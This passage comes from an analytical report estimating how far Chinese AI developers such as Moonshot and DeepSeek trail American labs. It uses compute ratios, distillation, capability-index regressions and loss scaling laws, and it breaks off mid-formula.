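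K3's lag depends heavily on the index. scaling01 puts it at about 1.5 months on the Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on a preliminary score of 155.5. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 completed a long hacking scenario once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. Moonshot AI concedes in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trails both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

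The announcement gives no figure for training compute, but we can estimate it roughly. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses to process that token. Kimi K2, the previous generation, had 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi K2*), which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training it on the same number of tokens would have taken about 10^25 FLOP (own calculations). The true figure may well be higher, because developers often train larger models on more text and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning.

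A run of 10^25 FLOP would be about a seventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier and which scored 150.0 on the Epoch index. K3 scored higher. To do that with a seventh of the compute, Moonshot's methods would have to be more efficient than the ones OpenAI used for GPT-5 by a factor equivalent to at least 7.7 a year, above the base case of 3 to 6. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens, the minimum falls to 3.7, which is within that range (own calculations). Whether K3 was unusually efficient therefore depends on the number of tokens, which the announcement leaves out.

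### Amodei's cost curve and the opposite reading

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek-V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". The cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about 4 each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, and V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. A year of progress at that rate would cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 4. Amodei added a factor of 2 because V3 was still somewhat worse than those models, so a cost about 8 times lower would be normal.

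Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei wrote the essay to defend export controls, so his figures are worth checking. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million is $45 million, which is consistent with "a few tens of millions". If the delay is 7 to 10 months instead of a full year, the expected cost ratio falls from 8 to between 4.5 and 6.3, and the implied American cost is $25 million to $35 million (own calculations), which is also consistent with that description.

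Amodei also objected to comparing one DeepSeek training run with the whole budget of an American company. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of 2 to 3 of what the major American developers had. With a compute ratio of 2 to 3, counted in chips, shared progress gives a lead of 3.1 to 4.9 months (own calculation, *g* = 5, *a* = 3). R1's four-month lag is in the middle of that range, so it is not an anomaly on this count, while V3 was further behind than the formula predicts. However, the report about the chips is unconfirmed, and the chips were a mixture of types, some of them weaker.

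R1 also benefited from its timing. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that everyone was spending little on it, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought large gains. Several companies could therefore build good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to end as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars.

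The opposite reading is that the two releases showed compute ratios do not predict leads. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) put this most strongly, though it also mentions distillation and smuggled chips. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, is more careful in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Lambert thinks K3 cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5, and that Moonshot did it with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic. In Lambert's account, DeepSeek had been very quick to adopt a new technique, whereas Moonshot did well at the familiar work of scaling up data, algorithms and training environments.

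Amodei's crossover point can't explain K3, because reasoning models were almost two years old by July 2026. Still, K3's lag of about five months on the Epoch index is within the usual range for Chinese models. K3 is evidence against a 10-month lead, but it hardly shows that the lead is gone. Amodei was right about the demand for chips. He argued that cheaper training leads companies to train better models for the same money, and Taboga finds that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1.

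### Three ways to make up for ten times less compute

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI considered three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: inventing better methods faster than the leaders do, reproducing their methods, or training on their models' outputs. Ho judges each approach by whether it helps the follower much more than the leader, since equal savings leave the gap unchanged.

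Scarcity does encourage invention. DeepSeek devised a form of attention that needs less memory (attention is how a model relates the words in a text to one another), and a developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). But testing ideas also takes compute. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Lambert joked with them that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand advanced chips. The leaders can also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

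Ho therefore thinks the leaders probably invent faster than the followers. K3 is some evidence for this. Moonshot AI says that new architecture, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. That is slightly below the usual estimate for the whole field, a factor of 3 a year.

Reproducing methods works better. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute, and Ho has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. Copies are often a little worse than the original, though. An academic team's imitation of AlphaFold 2 used about half the compute and scored 80% on a measure of accuracy where the original scored 90%. Leaders also copy followers, by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. K3's new attention mechanism is related to a design that academics introduced in late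 2024, and Alibaba has adopted a similar one.

How followers divide their research compute gives only mixed evidence of copying. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that MiniMax puts a relatively large share into final training runs, as one would expect of a company that copies, but that Zhipu AI does not. Ho doubts that reproducing methods makes up for having a tenth of the compute. The formula leads to the same conclusion, because instant and perfect reproduction is the case of shared progress, which leaves *R* at 10.

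### What a follower gains from the leader's outputs

Distillation is different because it transfers what a model has learned, not only the recipe for building it. (Strictly, the term means training on the stronger model's probabilities for every possible next word, which outsiders usually can't see.) DeepSeek itself showed how well distillation works by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's outputs. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

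| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model has a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters. It keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA (own calculation). Distillation saved several orders of magnitude of pretraining compute on MATH but only a factor of several on GPQA. Even a very large saving on one narrow skill is therefore weak evidence about general capability.

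There is little broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats the factor of 6 as an upper bound on distillation's effect. Another hint comes from OpenAI's small models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Even so, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

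Distillation doesn't require much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But small models learn less from distillation, distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and leaders can withhold their best models. Followers also still need some reinforcement learning of their own, in which a model learns by trial and error. Even so, Ho guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving, which would make it the most effective of the three approaches.

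### Putting copying into the formula

Suppose that training on the leader's outputs lets the follower reach a given capability with *s* times less compute, and that the leader gets no such saving. The follower then behaves as if it had *s* times more compute, so *R* becomes *R*/*s*:

*T* = ln(*R*/*s*) / ln(*g* × *a*).

For *R* = 10, *s* = 3, *g* = 5 and *a* = 3, this is

*T* = ln 3.33 / ln 15 = 1.204 / 2.708 = 0.44 years, or 5.3 months,

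compared with 10.2 months without copying. Since ln(*R*/*s*) = ln *R* − ln *s*, copying removes a fixed number of months from the lead, here 4.9, whether the original ratio was 10 or 100. The same subtraction applies if progress in methods is private. The follower still has to find its own methods, because the leader's outputs don't replace its experiments, but it needs less compute for training. The table gives the lead for a tenfold ratio (own calculations, *g* = 5).

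| Compute saved by copying | Effective ratio | Private, *a* = 3 | Shared, *a* = 3 | Shared, *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 17.2 months | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |
| *s* = 2 | 5 | 14.1 months | 7.1 months | 5.7 months |
| *s* = 3 | 3.3 | 12.3 months | 5.3 months | 4.2 months |
| *s* = 5 | 2 | 10.0 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |

If progress is shared, a threefold saving in compute gives a lag close to K3's on the Epoch index. This is only a loose check, because Moonshot's compute ratio is unknown.

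If *s* is larger than *R*, the formula gives a negative lead, which wrongly implies that the follower has overtaken the leader. The error comes from treating *s* as constant. Copying saves compute only for capabilities that the leader's models already have. Beyond that level, the follower has no better outputs to learn from, so *s* falls to 1 and it has to advance with a tenth of the leader's compute while the leader keeps improving. Copying can bring the follower very close, but it needs better methods or more compute of its own to get ahead.

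As a partial exception, Lambert points out that a student model can outperform its teacher. A follower can also combine the strengths of several teachers, and might then beat each of them on some tasks. Ho adds that catching up cheaply makes it easier to overtake the leader later, because the follower is already closer to the leader when it finds something new.

Copying also takes time, because the follower can't collect a model's outputs and train on them until the leader releases it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. K3's pretraining, which takes most of the compute in the estimate above, must have been largely finished when Fable 5 launched, so outputs from its public version could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

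### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data, and that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it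 omits the true cost of the copied data.

The agencies' account is weaker on R1. Their list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. The list may refer to later versions of the two models, but it can't explain how R1 did so well in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used other American models by then, but copying o1's reasoning would have been difficult because, as Amodei notes, OpenAI showed users only the final answers.

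*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's scientific self-reliance. DeepSeek had earlier said that it trained V3 on ordinary web data and had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI. That statement does not rule out accidental use, since the web contains a lot of ChatGPT-generated text. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports that Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to questions about a State Department cable on the subject.

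Some analysts think efficiency explains more. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had simplified attention calculations by an order of magnitude. Lambert believes that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", and that Chinese companies can put more of their compute into training because they have had fewer users to serve. Efficient attention can account for low costs, but it shortens the lag only while American developers have nothing as good. Moonshot has published its version, so they can adopt it.

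The volume of data is inconclusive. Ho uses a figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange for MiniMax. At that rate, 16 million exchanges come to 160 billion tokens, which is about 1% of what Moonshot used to pretrain K2 (own calculation), but 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

DeepSeek's own researchers made a more informative forecast. They expected a nine-month gap without distillation, which implies that distillation now shortens the lag by three to six months. That corresponds to a 2- to 4-fold reduction in compute (own calculation, *g* = 5, *a* = 3), which is about what Ho guessed from entirely different evidence and considerably more than Lambert allows in K3's case.

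## Studies of hundreds of models: regressing capability on training compute

Comparing two models, such as Kimi K3 and GPT-5, cannot separate the effect of compute from the quality of each developer's methods. With data on hundreds of models, researchers can estimate the two separately by regression, which finds the equation that best predicts every model's score from its training compute, release date and developer. The coefficient on compute, called the slope, estimates how much higher a model would score with ten times the compute if its date and developer stayed the same. Dividing that gain by the frontier's yearly progress converts a compute ratio into months. The ratio *R* here always compares training runs, not stocks of chips.

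### The 809-model study

In February 2026, Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT published *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, corrected for random guessing, and calculated compute from each model's parameters and training tokens. Most of the models are open-weight and come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Many are variants of one another. 770 of the leaderboard's entries derive from 211 base models, so the number of independent training runs is much smaller than 809.

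Their equation is

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ *c* + δ + ν + ε

where *y* is the score and *c* is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which straightens out the S-shaped curve that scores follow as compute grows. The term δ is common to all models from the same period and stands for shared progress. The term ν is common to all models from the same developer and stands for the "secret sauce" of the title, which includes private datasets, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers. Whatever is left over, ε, belongs to the individual model.

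The slope β is 0.79, so tenfold compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and tenfold compute raises them to 2.2 to 1, or a score of 69%. A model at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which rise to about 20 to 1, or a score of 95%. Tenfold compute therefore adds almost four times as many points at 50% as at 90%, although the model makes far fewer mistakes in both cases. Threefold compute moves the first model to 59% and the second to 93% (own calculations from the slope).

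Between the study's first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and its last (July 2024 to March 2025), shared progress was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of these periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the rate is about 3.5 times per year (own calculation), close to the usual estimate of 3. But the whole gain had already appeared by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024.

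*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found little shared progress on most benchmarks. It used results for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%. In mathematics the limit kept rising, and Mertens and colleagues likewise found more shared progress on a mathematics benchmark, 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Where better methods add nothing at a given amount of compute, a follower can catch up only by adding compute, and a tenfold ratio gives a lead of 17 months (own calculation, *g* = 5). Six benchmarks are too few to show that this holds for capability in general.

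Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on major developers alone, and then on the smaller and larger halves of those developers' models by training compute. The slopes in the table are theirs. I calculated the other figures, except the 7.5, from their coefficients. For the lead, I converted shared progress into a yearly factor *a* over 19.5 months and used the formula for shared progress with *g* = 5.

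| Sample | Slope | Score after tenfold compute, from 50% | Shared progress, first to last period | Lead at *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.79 | 69% | 7.5-fold | 10 months |
| Major developers, 122 models | 0.89 | 71% | 2.2-fold | 13 months |
| Smaller half, 61 models | 1.10 | 75% | 1.7-fold | 14 months |
| Larger half, 61 models | 0.47 | 61% | 51-fold | 7 months |

Compute matters least, and shared progress most, for the larger models, which are the most relevant to a race between leading developers. The estimates are rough because they rest on only 61 models, and in the two middle rows shared progress is not statistically different from zero. Still, the choice of sample alone can double the estimated lead.

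### How much of frontier progress came from compute

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, while 47% is specific to individual models. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They compare the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The two scored 30.2% and 84.6%, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between them, which adds 2.9, more than the whole difference. Shared progress adds 0.7 and developer effects add 0.3, while model-specific effects subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicted.

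The 5,000-fold rise exaggerates how fast frontier compute grew. Llama 2 70B was the best early model in the data, but OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B. The GPT-4.5 figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for closed models. It is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released more than four months after GPT-4.5.

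If one starts from GPT-4 instead and assumes that GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4, compute grew only 24-fold. That growth adds 1.1 to the log-odds, and shared progress adds 0.7. Compute's share of their combined contribution falls from 81% to 61% (own calculation, keeping the slope at 0.79).

Mertens and colleagues recognized this weakness and repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's estimates. The best late model was then DeepSeek-V3, and compute still made the largest contribution, 1.5. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24, probably because they counted all of V3's 671 billion parameters instead of only the 37 billion active ones. With Epoch AI's figure, compute adds only 0.5, less than shared progress (own calculation, same slope). This is only a rough check, because correcting every model of this type would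 also change the slope. Still, it shows that the figure of 80 to 90% depends heavily on a few uncertain compute estimates.

The result for low-compute models is more robust and matters more to followers. In January 2023, the smallest major-developer model to score 15% on MMLU-Pro needed 10^23.1 FLOP. A later one, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, needed 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. If small developers are included, the reduction is about 8,000-fold. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally. A follower with a small fraction of the leader's compute can therefore reach an old level of capability, even if it can't match the leader's newest model.

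### What developer effects say about countries

The developer effects measure how much more efficiently each company turns compute into capability than small developers do, after controlling for release date. The table gives them as compute factors (own calculations from the coefficients, except the published factors for DeepSeek and Microsoft).

| Developer | Country | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
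| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 |
| Meta | United States | 4.8 |
| Google | United States | 6.2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | United States | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | United States | 10 |
| xAI | United States | 13 |
| 01.AI | China | 23 |
| Microsoft | United States | 60.5 |
| Nvidia | United States | 62 |

The typical factor (geometric mean) is 15 for the seven American developers and 7 for the three Chinese ones, but this is weak evidence of an American advantage in methods. Microsoft and Nvidia account for nearly all of the difference, and without them the American figure is 8 (own calculation). Neither company led the frontier in this period, and a developer of small models can get a high factor through distillation.

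The individual factors are also very uncertain. OpenAI's 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 550 (own calculation from the standard error, holding the slope fixed), so the data don't establish that OpenAI is more efficient than a small developer. DeepSeek's low rank is also doubtful because its true factor could be many times higher if its other models' parameters were overcounted as V3's were.

Each developer effect is an average over two and a half years, so it can't show whether Chinese developers were catching up. Models from the same developer also differ. Those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for period. That spread equals 1.3 in log-odds, more than the 0.79 from a tenfold increase in compute (own calculation). This is why two models, such as Grok 4 and GPT-5, can rank in the opposite order from the one their compute would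 predict.

The effects do support the more limited conclusion that some know-how stays inside companies, so progress is not entirely shared. Mertens and colleagues point out that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. They also conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without more compute than its rivals. Their data are consistent with this, but a regression on companies cannot test it directly for countries.

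### How Epoch AI builds its capability index

MMLU-Pro can no longer measure a lead well once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by joining easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, using a technique from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues give the basic equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates models whose capability is near D. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

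Benchmarks can be compared because many models have taken several of them. If two models score alike on an easy test but one does much better on a hard test, the fit gives that model a higher capability. The fit adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. It doesn't use training compute or release dates, because an index that already assumed a link between compute and capability couldn't be used to measure that link.

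The numbers are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is worth about 24 points on the index (own calculation).

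The current version of the index uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI fits the equation with Bayesian statistics, which give each score a range of plausible values, and includes a model only if at least four of its results are neither very high nor very low. According to the documentation, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same capability gap can therefore look more than twice as large on one benchmark as on another.

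New results can shift old scores. For example, Kimi K3's score had risen from a preliminary 155.5 to 157.3 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released 4.4 months before K3 (own calculation), so the lag is still at the low end of the earlier estimates.

A single number also does not show differences in specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images. They also checked whether developers inflate their scores by training for well-known benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report publicly than on others, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference were real and only the follower trained for these benchmarks, the leader's advantage would appear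 about 2.6 months shorter than it is (own calculation, at 0.55 units a year).

### From the index to months

In Ho and colleagues' equation for capability and training compute, C = *k* ln F + *b*, two developers with equally good methods have the same *b*, so the gap between them is *k* ln *R*. Dividing by the frontier's yearly progress, *v*, gives the lead:

*T* = *k* ln *R* / *v*.

With their average *k* of 0.168 and *v* = 0.55 units a year, a threefold ratio gives

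*T* = 0.168 × 1.099 / 0.55 = 0.34 years, or 4.0 months,

compared with the 8.4 months already found for a tenfold ratio. The tenfold gap is about 9 points on the public index (own calculations).

The result depends directly on *k*, which differs between the three Llama families. The last column uses 0.69 units a year, the faster pace that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024. Apart from *k*, the values in the table are this report's own calculations.

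| Source of *k* | *k* | *R* = 3, *v* = 0.55 | *R* = 10, *v* = 0.55 | *R* = 10, *v* = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 2.9 months | 6.0 months | 4.8 months |
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 4.0 months | 8.4 months | 6.7 months |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 4.3 months | 9.0 months | 7.2 months |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4.8 months | 10.0 months | 8.0 months |

With the average *k*, a tenfold compute ratio gives a lead only slightly longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on the same index. This agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the uncertainty in *k* alone changes the estimated lead by four months. The pace of the frontier is also uncertain, and its 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year by itself puts the tenfold lead anywhere between 7 and 10 months (own calculation, *k* = 0.168).

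The same figures give a second estimate of how much compute contributes to frontier progress. Training compute adds 0.27 units a year if it grows fivefold annually, and Ho and colleagues find that better methods add 0.30. That makes compute's share a little under half (own calculation), well below the 80 to 90% that Mertens and colleagues estimate but not far from the 61% obtained by starting with GPT-4. Part of the remaining difference arises because the index includes reasoning models and the 809-model study does not.

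### Does the slope measure the effect of compute?

A regression slope equals the effect of compute only if nothing else that improves models rises with compute. But developers have improved their methods while increasing compute, so a model with ten times as much compute is usually a later model as well.

When Ho and colleagues fitted one line through all models with known compute and ignored release dates, *k* was 0.22, which makes a tenfold compute ratio worth 11 months. When they included release dates, they attributed much more of the improvement to time, and their results imply a *k* of about 0.12 and a lead of 6 months (own calculations, *v* = 0.55; the second *k* follows from their yearly gains of 0.37 units and 20-fold in efficiency). The true *k* probably lies between the two, as does the average from the Llama families. It can't be pinned down statistically because there are hardly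 any early models with huge amounts of compute or late frontier models with very little.

Comparing models within a family avoids this confusion but leaves very little data. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, Llama 2 70B is 15.2 points ahead of Llama 2 7B. Meta trained both on the same number of tokens, so the larger model used ten times as much compute. The gap equals 13 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. From Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 405B, the score rises by 8.0 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 7 months of progress. From the 70B version to the 405B version, it rises by only 4.6 points per tenfold increase, or 4 months (own calculations, treating the number of tokens as equal within each family).

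These scores have wide error margins, but the slope was also much lower for major developers' larger models in the 809-model study. The same compute ratio may produce a smaller capability gap at larger scales. If so, the average *k* overstates the lead between today's frontier developers, whose training runs are larger than any of Meta's in the sample.

The regressions may also understate the effect of compute. They treat better methods as a separate term that helps every developer equally, regardless of its compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth that capital and labour cannot explain, and argues that the approach is wrong for AI because most improvements have favoured large training runs. It cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which attributes 88% of efficiency gains between 2017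 and 2023 (in logarithmic terms) to the Transformer and to Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and the amount of training text. If this is right, much of the progress that the regressions attribute to the passage of time came from growth in compute.

Mertens and colleagues tested for such an effect by letting the slope change between periods. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as one would expect if newer methods favoured scale, but the change was not statistically significant. The Llama families suggest the opposite, since the newest and largest of the three has the lowest *k*. For now the evidence doesn't justify changing the formula in either direction.

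Missing data are another problem, because they can distort trends as well as add noise. Companies rarely disclose the training compute of closed models, so Epoch AI has no estimate for many of the best ones, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In the discussion of MIRI's study of catch-up progress, its author acknowledged that o1 reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and plausibly with less compute. Because there was no good estimate for o1, the very large Grok 3 became the starting point, which made later models look like a bigger improvement than they were.

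Reasoning models are the most serious difficulty in applying these slopes in 2026. The 809-model study excludes ten of them because its data do not capture the compute they use while answering. When they are included, frontier progress depends less on scale, though compute remains the largest factor. The three Llama families contain no reasoning models either. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took only about 18% more training compute than its base model V3, yet scores 6.6 points higher on the index. With *k* = 0.168, a gain of that size would normally require about five times as much compute (own calculation from Epoch AI's estimates).

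Reasoning training also sped up progress at the frontier, so a given capability gap now represents fewer months. According to Epoch AI, the best models without it improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. The 9-point gap from a tenfold compute ratio therefore represents a lead of 18 months at the old pace and 8 at the new one (own calculation). However, Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that its evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. In fields where answers are harder to check, progress may have stayed closer to the old pace, and the same compute ratio could then mean a longer lead.

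## The meek models dispute: from compute ratio to loss and benchmark gaps

If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold compute ratio is worth the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index however large the two training runs are. But loss and ordinary test scores have limits, so on those measures the gap between leader and follower eventually shrinks towards zero. In July 2025 Gundlach and colleagues concluded from this that "meek" models, those with small budgets, would end up almost as good as the most expensive ones. A year later the same three researchers, joined by Alex Fogelson and Zachary Brown, qualified that conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They found that the gap closes on some measures and widens for ever on others, even when both describe the same skill.

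### How loss falls with compute

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. As training compute C grows, loss follows

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀.

L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains because most sentences can continue in several ways. The first term is the reducible loss, and α sets how fast it falls.

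Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an early version in 2020, with no irreducible loss (L₀) and an exponent of 0.050. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added an L₀ of 1.69 and found that the reducible part of the loss falls with an exponent of 0.154. Their law is called Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it. The exponents differ mostly because Kaplan's describes the total loss and Hoffmann's describes only the reducible part. Nearly all the studies surveyed in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) find an exponent of about 0.05 for the total loss, and fitting Hoffmann's data without L₀ gives about the same value.

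Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. If the leader has *R* times the follower's training compute, its reducible loss is *R*^(−α) times the follower's. This is 70% for a tenfold compute ratio (10^(−0.155) = 0.70) and 84% for a threefold ratio. These percentages are the same at every scale, but the absolute gap shrinks as compute grows, as the table shows for a tenfold ratio (own calculations from their formula).

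| Follower's compute | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.550 | 2.295 | 0.255 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.116 | 1.991 | 0.125 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.904 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.800 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

Each time both developers multiply their compute by a hundred, the gap halves.

The exponent is less certain than these decimals suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce one of Hoffmann's three fits and found that the published values did not match the data. Error margins as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also led by Gundlach, obtained 0.093 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. The table shows the effect on a compute ratio (own calculations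 from the exponents).

| Source of the exponent | α | Leader's share of follower's reducible loss, *R* = 3 | Same, *R* = 10 | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as Gundlach and colleagues use it | 0.155 | 84% | 70% | 90-fold |
| GPT-4's published loss curve, refitted in *Logarithmic-time Schedules* | 0.120 | 88% | 76% | 320-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 0.093 | 90% | 81% | 1,700-fold |
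| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, own training runs | 0.074 | 92% | 84% | 12,000-fold |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each fit has its own L₀ and the exponent depends on it. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the exponent fitted to the same training runs ranges from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on how high L₀ is allowed to be. Papers also disagree about whether L₀ is large. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits a newer law, called Farseer, whose irreducible loss is close to zero, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that dropping the constant makes the fits much worse and the exponents far too small. Since loss can't fall below zero, the gap must close eventually whatever the value of L₀, and the disagreement is about how soon.

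### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The follower spends $1,000 on each new model for ever. The leader raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, which is the fivefold yearly growth in training compute divided by a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware. Both get the better hardware, and both get shared algorithmic progress of 2.8 times a year. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) and the leader's 14-fold. After *t* years the loss gap is

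ΔL = A × C₀^(−α) × (3.92^(−α*t*) − 14^(−α*t*)),

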